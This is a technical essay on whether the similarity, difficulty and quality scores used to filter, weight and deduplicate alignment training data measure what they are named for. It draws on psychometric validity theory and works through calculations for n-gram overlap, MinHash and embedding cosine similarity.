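# Construct validity of the similarity and informativeness measures used to select alignment data

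## How scores decide which alignment data a model is trained on

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text from a very large corpus. Developers then train it on alignment data, a set of examples that teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An instruction-response example pairs a prompt with one answer for the model to imitate. A preference pair contains a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one, and training moves the model toward that answer.

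Developers usually have more alignment data than they want to use. The candidate examples form the pool, and the budget is how much of the pool they may keep. A pool of two million examples is too large to read one by one, so developers score each example on properties such as how closely it resembles others or how much a model could learn from it. Software then uses the scores to choose which examples to keep. The people who built these scores named them ("diversity", "difficulty", "quality"), and two scores with the same name can rank the same examples quite differently. A score has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after.

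### Three decisions on one small pool

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a pool of ten instruction-response examples and can select six for training. The developer scores each example for redundancy (how much it repeats the content of other examples in the pool), difficulty (how hard the response is for a given model to predict from the prompt) and prompt-response fit (how much the response depends on the prompt and how well it answers it).

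| Example | What the pipeline does with it |
|---|---|
| 1. How to boil an egg | Keeps it, weight 1 |
| 2. The same question and answer, word for word | Drops it as an exact copy |
| 3. The same advice in other words | Drops it as a near-duplicate |
| 4. The capital of France | Drops it as too easy |
| 5. A request for a poem, with a recipe as the answer | Drops it for poor fit |
| 6. A proof that the square root of 2 is irrational | Keeps it, weight 2 |
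| 7. A Python sorting function | Keeps it, weight 1 |
| 8. A summary of a news article | Keeps it, weight 1 |
| 9. A refusal to explain counterfeiting | Keeps it, weight 1 |
| 10. A refusal to explain burglary | Keeps it, weight 1 |

Deduplication removed examples 2 and 3, which is sound only if a high similarity score between two examples means that the second would teach the model nothing beyond the first. Filtering removed examples 4 and 5, on the assumption that examples on the wrong side of a cut-off are worse for training than those on the right side. Weighting made the proof count double, which assumes that the distances between scores are meaningful, not just their order. This is the strongest of the three assumptions, because filtering can still work with badly spaced scores if the ranking near the cut-off is right.

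### The same decisions in working pipelines

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows these decisions at full scale because its developers released the data and filtering statistics along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the instruction-response set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model holds about 2.27 million examples. The developers weighted the data by repeating prompts, some up to 16 times with different responses, and a single mathematics source makes up a third of the set. They also reduced the share of chat topics of little use to the model, such as image requests and excess basic greetings.

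Their filters for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model earns rewards for good answers, select prompts by difficulty. The model about to enter training attempted each problem eight times, and the developers discarded any problem it solved more than five times (62.5 per cent). For some of the general chat prompts, a separate model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the developers compared each response with a reference answer using the F1 score, a measure of overlap between two texts. They dropped prompts with an average score below 0.1 or above 0.8. The first procedure checks whether answers are right and the second measures how closely they match a reference, so testing would be needed to show whether the two rank the same prompts in the same order.

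Ettinger and colleagues selected mathematics prompts for a variant that skips the instruction-response stage by grouping questions from three large sources by meaning and keeping one per group. With other sources and further filters, they ended up with 13,300 prompts.

Preference pairs are also filtered. The Olmo 3 developers found that the preferred answer was often much longer than the rejected one, so models learned to be wordy. In the chat and multi-turn data, they capped the difference at 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, includes a filter based on instruction-following difficulty, a ratio that compares how predictable a response is with and without its prompt. The filter first discards examples where the prompt doesn't help predict the response, then a share of those where the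 prompt helps most, because it treats them as too easy. It therefore uses one ratio to measure two different things, poor fit between prompt and response at the high end and low difficulty at the low end.

CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing post-training data, defines a duplicate in three ways (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Its exact deduplicator compares fingerprints of the normalised text, and its near-duplicate detector estimates the overlap of three-character strings. Its embedding deduplicator compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that those with similar meanings should lie close together. On the invented pool, the exact method would catch example 2 and miss example 3. Character overlap would probably also miss example 3 if the rewording were thorough, and the embedding method has the best chance of catching it.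 The library's default cut-off for character overlap is 0.85, and its sample configuration sets 0.92 for embeddings. These numbers are on different scales, so the embedding rule is not necessarily stricter.

*CuraWeb* (2026), a study of pretraining data, found that the same cut-off corresponds to very different degrees of similarity in different embedding models. It also found that deleting a document after a single close match systematically removes rare and valuable technical texts. It replaced the single cut-off with penalties that accumulate over several matches. Alignment pools are smaller and written differently, so the size of the effect may differ, but what a cut-off means should still depend on the embedding model.

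The practice of combining several scores into one selection rule owes much to DEITA, the method introduced in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). DEITA uses one model trained to score the complexity of an instruction and another trained to score the quality of a response. It multiplies the two scores, sorts the pool by the product and works down the list, skipping any example whose embedding is too close to that of one already selected. From a pool of 300,000 examples it chose 6,000, and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, against 5.84 for a random 6,000. The published rule for closeness contains a slip. It keeps an example if its "distance" to the nearest selected example is below 0.9, which would favour near-copies, so the rule makes sense only if the number is a similarity.

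Filters can also interfere with one another. *Seed-Coder* (2025), which presents a family of models for programming, removed examples with wrong answers and, separately, examples with difficulty below 3 out of 10. Harder examples contained more errors, so the quality filter removed many of the examples the difficulty filter was meant to favour. *Seed-Coder* recovered some of the hard examples by having the model run its code and correct its own mistakes.

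### What it means for a score to be valid

Psychologists faced these problems long before machine learning researchers did, and their terms apply here. A construct is a property that a score should capture but that nobody can observe directly, such as physical fitness or redundancy. A measure is a procedure that produces a number, such as taking a resting pulse or calculating the share of character strings that two examples have in common. Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the construct behind them. *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which brought this theory to the scoring of machine-written text, credits the term to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955).

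Reliability comes first, because a score that is mostly noise cannot reflect anything. It is the share of a score's variance that is stable across repeated or equivalent measurements. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as a true score T plus random error E, and defines

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X).

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that does not come from random error. If scores have a variance of 10 and random error contributes 2 of it, reliability is 0.8. A developer can estimate reliability by asking a language model to grade the same responses twice and correlating the two sets of grades. As Xiao and colleagues note, random error also limits the correlation between two scores to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the limit is about 0.59, so a modest correlation may reflect noisy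 scores more than different constructs.

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still be useless for ranking examples. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) reports that DEITA's quality scorer gave a 3 to all of the paper's single-turn examples.

Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. For example, if resting pulse and mile time both reflect fitness, people with a low resting pulse should tend to run a fast mile. Likewise, if character overlap and embedding distance both reflect redundancy, they should identify mostly the same pairs of examples as repetitive. They need not agree perfectly, since embeddings are used to catch the paraphrases that character overlap misses.

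Discriminant validity, which Xiao and colleagues call divergent validity, means that measures of different traits can be told apart, even when they share a method. For example, questionnaires on fitness and optimism might correlate strongly because some people tick the high boxes on every form. This habit creates method variance, which is variation that comes from the way of measuring rather than from the trait. A similar problem occurs in data selection with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. Liu and colleagues tried using it to score complexity. A model trained on the 6,000 examples with the most surprising responses scored 4.06 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for random selection. The examples with high perplexity typically had very short responses, so the score was partly measuring brevity. But measures can also correlate because the traits themselves do. In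 Seed-Coder's data, hard examples did contain more errors, and good measures of difficulty and quality should reflect that.

A selection score has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome that matters, in this case the behaviour of the trained model. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) defines data quality this way. The study sorts examples into bins by each metric and trains on the bins under equal budgets. It counts a metric as closer to "quality" if training on its high bin gives lower perplexity on held-out text and answers that a judge model rates more highly. This test may be all a developer needs for choosing data, but it doesn't establish what the metric measures. For example, one of the metrics is length in tokens, which could pass the test on one pool and fail on the next without anyone knowing why.

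Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) proposed the multitrait-multimethod design to examine agreement and separation together. A researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and puts all the correlations in one table. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the traits are the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of summaries, and the methods are the several raters who grade them. For alignment data, the traits could be redundancy, difficulty and prompt-response fit, and the methods could be lexical (word overlap and counts), embedding (vector distance) and information-based (model probabilities), giving nine scores for each example. Scores that share a trait should correlate more strongly than scores that share only a method. No published study appears to have run the full design on the scores used to select alignment data, so the existing evidence comes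 from tests of parts of it.

### When a repetition filter removes refusals

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides a typical refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the particular request. The rationale varies across a safety dataset, but the statement hardly changes. A filter that measures overlap between whole responses weights each word of the statement as heavily as each word of the rationale, so it can mistake two short refusals on unrelated subjects for near-duplicates, as examples 9 and 10 in the invented pool show.

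Suppose a larger pool has 1,000 examples, 40 of them refusals, which is about the share of safety prompts in the Olmo 3 reasoning set. The refusals use five stock statements, and a loose filter keeps one refusal for each while removing a tenth of the other examples. The pool shrinks to 869 examples, an unremarkable cut of 13 per cent, but refusals fall from 4 per cent of the data to about 0.6 per cent. This pipeline is hypothetical. Olmo 3's own repetition filter avoids the problem because it looks for sentences and phrases repeated many times within a single response and never compares one example with another. It removed fewer than one in 10,000 examples from each of the three safety sources.

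There are good reasons to remove some repetition from safety data. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a project on safety filters for Southeast Asian languages, deleted training examples that a simple classifier could label with confidence from their words alone, ignoring word order. This cut the data from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language. The concern was that a model would learn shortcuts, such as treating commands as harmful and questions as safe. Kim and Kim found a similar problem with stock refusals. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on full refusals, it complied with only 40 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. When they cut the refusal statement and kept the rationale, compliance rose to 65 per cent. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 per cent on one test set and rose from 2 to 6 per cent on another.

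Most of what is useful in a refusal is therefore in the part that varies between examples. Compliance with harmless requests reached 75 per cent with rationales that named the requested action, against 63 per cent with generic ones. Deleting a whole example as a duplicate loses its rationale, which cutting only the stock sentence would keep. The total number of deletions would not reveal this loss, but developers could find it before training by counting the refusals among the rejected examples. CuratorKIT, for example, writes every rejected example to a file with the reason for its rejection.

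## Stating what a score is supposed to measure

A filter that wrongly flags refusals as duplicates may measure shared wording accurately but still measure redundancy poorly. Before testing a score, a developer must therefore write down which property it should measure.

### What "similar" can mean

Two examples can be similar in at least four ways. They can use the same wording, mean the same thing, deal with the same topic, or have the same effect on a model trained on them. The invented pairs below are similar in some of these ways but not others. Each prompt comes with a correct answer.

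| Pair | Wording | Meaning | Topic | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I handle a Python exception?" / "How do I handle a python?" | Nearly the same | Different | Different | Different |
| "How long does an egg take to boil?" / the same question and answer in Swahili | Different | Same | Same | Probably different |
| "What caused the First World War?" / "Write a limerick about the Battle of the Somme" | Different | Different | Same | Different |
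| "Three pens cost £2 each. What is the total?" / "A car drives at 60 km/h for two hours. How far does it go?" | Different | Different | Different | Probably the same |

Two texts that mean the same thing always share a topic, but two texts can share a topic and differ in meaning, as the First World War pair does. The last column is a prediction, and it depends on the model. For example, a model already fluent in Swahili might learn nothing from the translated egg question beyond what it had learned from the English one.

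*Prismatic Synthesis* (2025), a method for making training data more varied, gets close to measuring the effect itself. It groups examples by their gradients in a small model, which show how training on each example would change that model's parameters. The questions about pens and cars could then fall into one group even though their subjects differ.

A score can also drift from one of these properties to another. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain how this happens with cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between embeddings. Suppose an embedding had one part for the claim a text makes (c) and another for its topic (z). The cosine similarity of two texts would be

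(c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / (√(‖c₁‖² + ‖z₁‖²) × √(‖c₂‖² + ‖z₂‖²)).

If the texts have identical topic parts of length 3 and claim parts of length 1, unrelated claims give a similarity of (0 + 9) / 10 = 0.9, and directly opposed claims still give (−1 + 9) / 10 = 0.8. Real embeddings don't divide so neatly, but the problem occurs in practice. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, had trouble getting negative similarities from raw embeddings of questionnaire statements, even for opposing values. They recovered the oppositions by subtracting the average embedding of the whole questionnaire, which removed much of what the statements had in common. In alignment data, an answer that recommends a medicine and one that warns against it could look like near-duplicates for the same reason.

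### What "informative" can mean

An informative example may be hard to predict, dependent on its prompt, new to the dataset, or useful for training. Each row below gives two invented examples that differ in the named property.

| Property | More of it | Less of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to predict | "What is 4,817 × 936?" "4,508,712." | "What is 2 + 2?" "4." |
| Dependent on its prompt | "What is the capital of Peru?" "Lima." | The same question, answered "Happy to help!" |
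| New to the dataset, in a pool full of questions about capitals | "Which sea does the Danube flow into?" "The Black Sea." | "What is the capital of Peru?" "Lima." |
| Useful for training | "What is 4,817 × 936?" "4,508,712." | The same question, answered "4,508,721." |

The answers to both sums depend entirely on the prompt, but only one sum is hard. A model can easily predict both "Lima" and "Happy to help!", but "Happy to help!" would fit almost any prompt. The Danube question is no harder than the one about Peru, and it is more informative only because of the other examples in the pool. A model that can't multiply would assign about the same probability to the right and wrong products, and training on the wrong one would teach it an error.

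Difficulty here means being hard to predict, while prompt-response fit is mainly about how much the response depends on the prompt. Researchers have interpreted the instruction-following difficulty ratio as both, which is one reason to distinguish them. Novelty is the opposite of redundancy, so it is ambiguous in every way that "similar" is, since an example can repeat an old meaning in new words.

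An example's usefulness can't be determined by inspecting the example alone, because it also depends on the model, the rest of the data and the developer's goal. If a developer defines informativeness as usefulness, measuring it requires a training run, and any score that takes less compute is a prediction of that run's result.

### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1972) argued that there is no general similarity to measure. Any two things share at least one property, but never all of them. Counting shared properties doesn't help either. If a property is just a class of things, then in a world of n things, any two of them are both members of exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes. In a pool of ten examples, each pair would share 256 properties, whether the two were duplicates or unrelated.

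Which properties are important depends on the purpose of the comparison. Goodman observed that at an airport, a pilot compares bags by weight, while a passenger compares them by destination and owner. He called "is similar to" "little more than a blank to be filled". Once someone specifies the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing, since "similar in destination" only means "going to the same place".

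This objection is serious for any score described only as "similarity", but much weaker for a score described as the share of three-character strings that two texts have in common. Goodman himself allowed that if many laboratory methods of comparing hues or pitches produce closely matching maps, nearness on the map can reasonably be treated as a standard measure under those conditions. Such agreement between methods is close to convergent validity. But he also held that reliable measures of each quality would not add up to a constant measure of overall similarity between objects, which counts against using one blended similarity score for every decision.

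Human raters can also interpret similarity differently. Bär, Zesch and Gurevych (2011), in *A Reflective View on Text Similarity*, asked three people how similar 50 pairs of short news texts were. Two people's ratings correlated at 0.83 and 0.85 with earlier ratings of the same pairs, and the third person's at 0.65. The third person had also considered how the texts were organised, for example whether both went from an introduction to a quotation to somebody's reaction. The question hadn't specified which aspects of the texts to compare, so none of the raters had made a mistake.

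Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, treat an overall similarity judgement as a weighted average of similarities in separate respects, with weights that each rater chooses privately. One of their pairs describes a windsurfer and a surfer. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scores 5 for "the base of the object", since both stand on a board, and 1 for "the way the object is propelled". A rater who gives the board 80 per cent of the weight arrives at 4.2, and one who gives it 20 per cent arrives at 1.8. Their dataset therefore specifies the respect in which each pair is to be compared.

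The respect in which texts are compared needs to be stated precisely. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) relabelled that dataset's validation set and found discrepancies on 55 per cent of the items. They attributed these to errors in the original labels, badly defined respects and an unclear task. A later revision, *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025), used a language model to rewrite the respects, for example replacing "animal" with "species of animal". Sometimes it is easier to state what to leave out. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) compares documents after subtracting the content they share with another text. For refusals, a developer could ask how similar two responses are without the stock statement.

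The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, offered a way to make the choice of respects explicit. He described each object as a set of features. In one version of his model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = f(A∩B) / [f(A∩B) + α·f(A−B) + β·f(B−A)],

where f is the weight of a set of features, A∩B holds the features that a and b share, and A−B holds those that only a has. The numbers α and β set how much the unshared features count. If both are 1 and all features weigh the same, the formula gives the number of shared features divided by the total, known as Jaccard overlap. Suppose a short answer has 4 features, all of which also occur in a long answer with 20. Their Jaccard overlap is 0.2. With α = 1 and β = 0, the short answer's similarity to the long one is 1, and the long answer's similarity to the short one is 0.2. Deduplication needs this directional version,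 because deleting the short answer loses nothing and deleting the long one loses 16 features.

Someone still has to choose the features. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of Tversky's model, argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so no one can define features independently of context. Software avoids this circularity because its developer specifies the features, such as three-character strings. Testing can then show whether those features suit the decision.

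Failing to specify how items are similar causes further trouble when software turns similar pairs into groups. Goodman imagined three discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. A French poem, a French recipe and a recipe in verse overlap in the same way. If a pipeline groups these texts because each pair is similar, and then keeps only one, it loses the French, the verse or the recipe content, depending on which text it keeps.

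### Is it enough that a score works?

When a developer is selecting data from one pool to train one model for one fixed goal, what a score is called hardly matters as long as it picks data that trains a better model. Tests against trained models are the proper evidence in that case.

A pragmatist who selects data by training results still needs a construct, because those results are benchmark scores, and a developer who relies on a benchmark must know what it measures. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, surveyed 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. For 48.5 per cent of these datasets, the creators evaluated the dataset through the performance of a new model. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model may do well by learning shortcuts, so its performance may reveal little about the dataset's diversity.

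A score can also predict well because of something it is not supposed to measure. Li and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that agrees with human labels partly because both mark African American English as toxic. The score would correlate well with the labels but misclassify polite text in that dialect. A developer who had stated that dialect should not affect the score would know to test whether it does.

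Their own worked example shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a side effect. They built a score for gratitude from embeddings of short comments. Topic features alone accounted for about 78 per cent of the score's variance, but adding the score to topic and style features still improved the prediction of human labels, from 0.966 to 0.983 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The topic features came from word counts, which would include "thanks", so some of what they removed as topic was probably gratitude.

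If a developer cares only about predicted gains, "predicted gain" is the accurate name for the score. Calling it "difficulty" or "diversity" encourages others to use it where nobody has checked that it predicts gains.

### When measures of one thing need not agree

The multitrait-multimethod design assumes that measures of the same trait correlate, which holds if the trait causes the measures. Thermometers in the mouth and ear agree because the same body heat causes both readings. Psychologists write this relationship as y = λη + ε, where y is a reading, η is the construct, λ is how strongly the construct affects the reading, and ε is error. If two such measures are reliable but don't correlate, at least one measures something else.

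Other constructs work the opposite way. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, a guide to judging research on measurement instruments, uses stress as its example. A questionnaire might ask about job loss, a death in the family and divorce. These events add to stress, but people who lose their jobs need not also be bereaved, so low correlations between the answers are no fault. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, trace the spread of this idea to an article by Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox (1991), and separate two cases that researchers often confuse:

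- causes of a construct: η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ, where ζ stands for causes that nobody measured
- parts of a composite: C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with nothing left over, because the score is defined as this sum.

DEITA's score is also a composite, though it multiplies complexity and quality instead of adding them, and a low correlation between the two would not count against it. It is less clear whether character overlap and embedding distance should be treated as parts of a composite. If both are supposed to detect the same repeated content, low agreement counts against their validity. If a developer defines redundancy as any repetition, verbatim or reworded, the two can be parts of a composite and may often disagree.

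This lets anyone excuse a disappointing correlation by declaring the construct a composite afterwards. Deciding beforehand whether the construct is a composite prevents this. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, notes that dropping one of several interchangeable measures may only make a score less reliable, while dropping part of a composite can change what the construct is. The developer of a composite must therefore justify the choice of parts and their weights, and provide evidence that each part measures what it is named for.

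Measurement theorists disagree about whether a construct's causes can serve as measures of it. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, argued that they can, but called their defence a minority report and said the predominant view is that measures depend on the construct. The dispute matters less for selection scores than in psychology, because a developer can simply define a composite score without assuming that it reflects an unobserved construct.

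### Definitions in dataset work

Dataset creators often don't state what they want to measure. In a survey by Zhao and colleagues, only 52.9 per cent of datasets came with an explicit reason for wanting diverse data. The creators of several datasets claimed diverse weather, but one dataset sorted weather into nine categories and another into three. Some creators treated size as if it were diversity. Zhao and colleagues propose that creators define the construct, choose observable signs of it, and then test whether the resulting measure is reliable and valid.

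Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, criticise calling a number "instruction diversity" when it reflects only variety of meaning, because readers will assume it covers more. They also borrow a distinction from ecology between richness (how many kinds there are), evenness (how equally the data is spread over them) and disparity (how different the kinds are). A pool with 20 topics, one of which fills 90 per cent of it, is richer but much less even than a pool with 10 equal topics. Adding examples can't reduce richness, but it can make the data less even. Two developers who both report a "more diverse" pool may therefore have made opposite changes.

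These arguments are supported by a literature survey, but they don't show that clearer definitions produce better models. Definitions alone don't produce good tests either. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that measure social concepts in text. All at least partly defined their construct, but none fully demonstrated discriminant validity, and only one fully tested its measure against an outside outcome. A definition is useful for testing only if it commits the developer to predictions that could turn out wrong.

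### A template for one score

The template below can be used to write down such a commitment, and its right-hand column gives an example for a hypothetical redundancy score. The template works best alongside a small set of examples that clearly have the property, clearly lack it or are borderline. Li and colleagues recommend collecting these examples before any scoring.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
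|---|---|---|
| Construct | The property in one sentence, what it excludes, and whether it causes the measures or is a composite of them | How much of an example's advice or reasoning the pool already contains, in any wording. Excludes shared topic. Causes the measures. |
| Unit scored | An example, a pair or a dataset, and any model or pool the number depends on | One example, relative to the rest of the current pool |
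| Decision served | Weighting, filtering or deduplication, and what it takes for granted | Deduplication. Takes for granted that the deleted content survives elsewhere in the pool. |
| What should change the score | Edits that add or remove the property | Adding a paraphrase of the example to the pool raises it |
| What should not change the score | Edits that leave the property alone | Swapping one stock refusal sentence for another |
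| Finding that would refute it | A result, with a number, fixed before the test | Among 100 pairs of refusals with different rationales, more than 10 score above the cut-off for duplicates |

For a difficulty score, the second entry must name the model, since a problem that a small model can't solve may be easy for a large one. It is less clear how to treat response length. Longer answers give a model more chances to make mistakes, so some of the effect of length may reflect real difficulty. A developer who thinks length doesn't affect difficulty should list it among the things that should not change the score, then compare scores for long and short answers to problems that people judge equally hard.

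## What similarity measures compute

Once a developer has defined what "similar" should mean, the next step is to check what the available scores calculate. Most compare words, embeddings or gradients, and some newer ones compare a model's predictions. The invented prompts below show how these measures differ.

| Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Original: "Which wild berries are safe to eat?" | Blackberries and bilberries |
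| Paraphrase: "Can you name some edible berries that grow wild?" | Blackberries and bilberries |
| Negated copy: "Which wild berries are not safe to eat?" | Holly berries and deadly nightshade |

A redundancy score should place the original closer to the paraphrase than to the negated copy, because the original and the paraphrase teach the same facts. A score for shared wording should place the original closer to the negated copy, because they have more words in common.

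### Words

The simplest lexical measures cut each text into overlapping sequences of n words or characters, called n-grams. Jaccard overlap, which appeared earlier as a special case of Tversky's formula, divides the number of distinct n-grams that two texts share by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A∩B| / |A∪B|.

The original has six word pairs, ignoring punctuation: "which wild", "wild berries", "berries are", "are safe", "safe to" and "to eat". The negated copy has seven, because it loses "are safe" and gains "are not" and "not safe". The two prompts share five of the eight distinct pairs, so their overlap is 0.63. The paraphrase has eight word pairs, none of which occurs in the original.

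| Unit | Original and paraphrase | Original and negated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 2/14 = 0.14 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Word pairs | 0/14 = 0 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Word triples | 0/12 = 0 | 3/8 = 0.38 |

Each edit lowers the overlap more when the word sequences are longer, but all three versions rank the negated copy as closer. The same edit lowers the overlap less in a longer text. Adding one word in the middle of a text with n distinct word pairs removes one pair and creates two, so the overlap with the unedited text is (n − 1)/(n + 2). This is 0.63 for the original, which has six pairs, and 0.99 for a text with 200.

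Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for post-training data that treats two samples as duplicates if their seven-character sequences overlap by at least 0.95. The original and the negated copy overlap by only 0.62, so the filter would keep both. But adding the same "not" to a text longer than about 280 characters would leave the overlap above 0.95, and the filter would treat the two opposite requests as duplicates. Reflection AI also warns of the reverse error, since paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can all score low. For command-line tasks, it added embedding checks and up to 460 descriptive tags per task.

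Comparing every pair in a pool of 2.27 million examples would take about 2.6 trillion comparisons. MinHash speeds up each comparison by estimating the overlap from a short summary of each text. A hash function assigns every n-gram a number that is effectively random but always the same for that n-gram, and MinHash records the smallest number in each text. Every n-gram in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two minimums match only if the n-gram with that number occurs in both texts. The chance of a match is therefore J. Repeating this with k hash functions and taking the share of matches gives an estimate of J with standard error √(J(1 − J)/k). For the word pairs of the original and the negated copy, 64 hash functions give a standard error of 0.06.

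Locality-sensitive hashing reduces the number of comparisons. It divides the minimums into b bands of r each and compares two texts only if they match on a whole band, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ.

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web text, used 16 bands of 4. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which builds pretraining data in several languages, used 14 bands of 8. A pair with an overlap of 0.625 would become a candidate about 93 per cent of the time with the first settings and 28 per cent with the second. Both pipelines then check the candidates against a cut-off of 0.8. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* joins all matching pairs into clusters and keeps one text from each, so it can delete a text that barely resembles the one it keeps if a chain of close matches connects them.

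Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, added a second check, edit similarity, which takes word order into account. It divides the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracts the result from 1. Counting in words, the negated copy scores 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 against the original, above their cut-off of 0.8, and the paraphrase scores 0. Many of the near-duplicates they found on the web came from templates, such as flight adverts that differed only in places, months and the number of flights. Deleting such adverts loses little information, but deleting templated refusals would also remove the rationales they contain.

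Text length can also cause other lexical methods to miss duplicates or produce false matches. Lee and colleagues also removed any run of 50 tokens that occurred in more than one text. This method can't detect duplicates among texts shorter than 50 tokens, which made up 90 per cent of their dataset of single news sentences. In *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023), SimHash, a different way of summarising the words in a text, produced false matches among long documents, so the developers stopped using it to delete documents of more than 6,000 characters.

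BM25, a formula from search engines, gives rare words more weight. It scores how well a text d matches a query q:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d)·(k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁·(1 − b + b·|d|/L)].

The sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is the length of d, and L is the average length of texts in the pool. The settings k₁ and b control how much repetition and length affect the score. A common version of the rarity weight is IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)) for a word that occurs in n of N texts. In a pool of 10,000 examples, "berries" would have a weight of 6.2 if 20 examples contained it, and "are" would have a weight of 0.7 if 5,000 did.

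With the original as the query, BM25 gives the paraphrase substantial credit for sharing "wild" and "berries". But the negated copy contains every word of the query, and its extra "not" lowers the score only by making the text slightly longer. BM25 is also sensitive to topic. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of finding training data for a target task. For a target question asking whether a sentence about a basketball player was plausible, BM25 picked a reading exercise about the 2016 NBA Finals, which matched the topic but required a different skill.

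### Embeddings

An embedding model splits a text into tokens and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Its layers then adjust each vector using the surrounding ones, so "safe" can end up with a different vector when "not" comes before it. Pooling turns these token vectors into a single vector for the text, usually by averaging them or by taking the last one. If the final token vectors are h₁ to h_T, the average is

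v = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T.

A similarity score depends on which text is embedded. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), a study of how much training data models memorise, joined each question to its answer before embedding them together. *CuratorKIT* chooses which fields to embed according to the type of data. If the embedding averages the token vectors, a 7-token prompt joined to a 93-token answer supplies only 7 per cent of the vectors, so two different questions with similar long answers may look like duplicates.

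Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. To find redundant examples, software looks for each example's nearest neighbour, the one with the highest cosine. If all vectors have length 1, then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so Euclidean distance gives the same neighbours. In large pools, an index usually restricts the search to promising regions, which saves time but can miss a neighbour. *CuratorKIT* keeps its index from one run to the next, so its result for an example can depend on data from an earlier run.

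Many embedding models learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. Training pulls the vectors of each pair together and pushes unrelated texts apart. Such a model is designed to place the berry paraphrase near the original even though the two share no word pairs. Training does not guarantee that the model will place the negated copy far away, unless the data contained enough contrasts between sentences and their negations. The negated copy has nearly the same words as the original, and a shared topic can outweigh opposed claims, as the earlier calculation showed.

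The language of a text can affect its embedding as much as its topic does. Xia and colleagues looked for training data similar to a Bengali question about a short passage. They tried BM25 and the cosine between a language model's hidden states (its internal vectors) at the last token of each text. Both methods picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, one filling in a missing word and the other classifying hate speech. Their gradient method picked an English question about a passage. They chose this single case as an illustration, but it shows that a similarity score can be high when two texts share a language but not a task.

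A word's frequency can also affect its cosine values. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) examined 2,710 pairs of words used in the same sense. Cosine fell by about 0.01 with each doubling of a word's frequency, after controlling for its number of senses, its form and whether it was a noun. At that rate, cosine would be about 0.1 lower for a word a thousand times as common as a rare one, even though the meanings matched equally well.

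### Can cosine values be arbitrary?

A more basic objection is that cosine similarity can depend on how a model learned its embeddings, even when the model's predictions don't. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies simple linear models of the kind that recommend films or products. Such a model learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts the user's interest from the inner product of the two. Tripling the first number in every item's vector and dividing the first number in every user's vector by three leaves all the predictions the same but changes the cosines between items.

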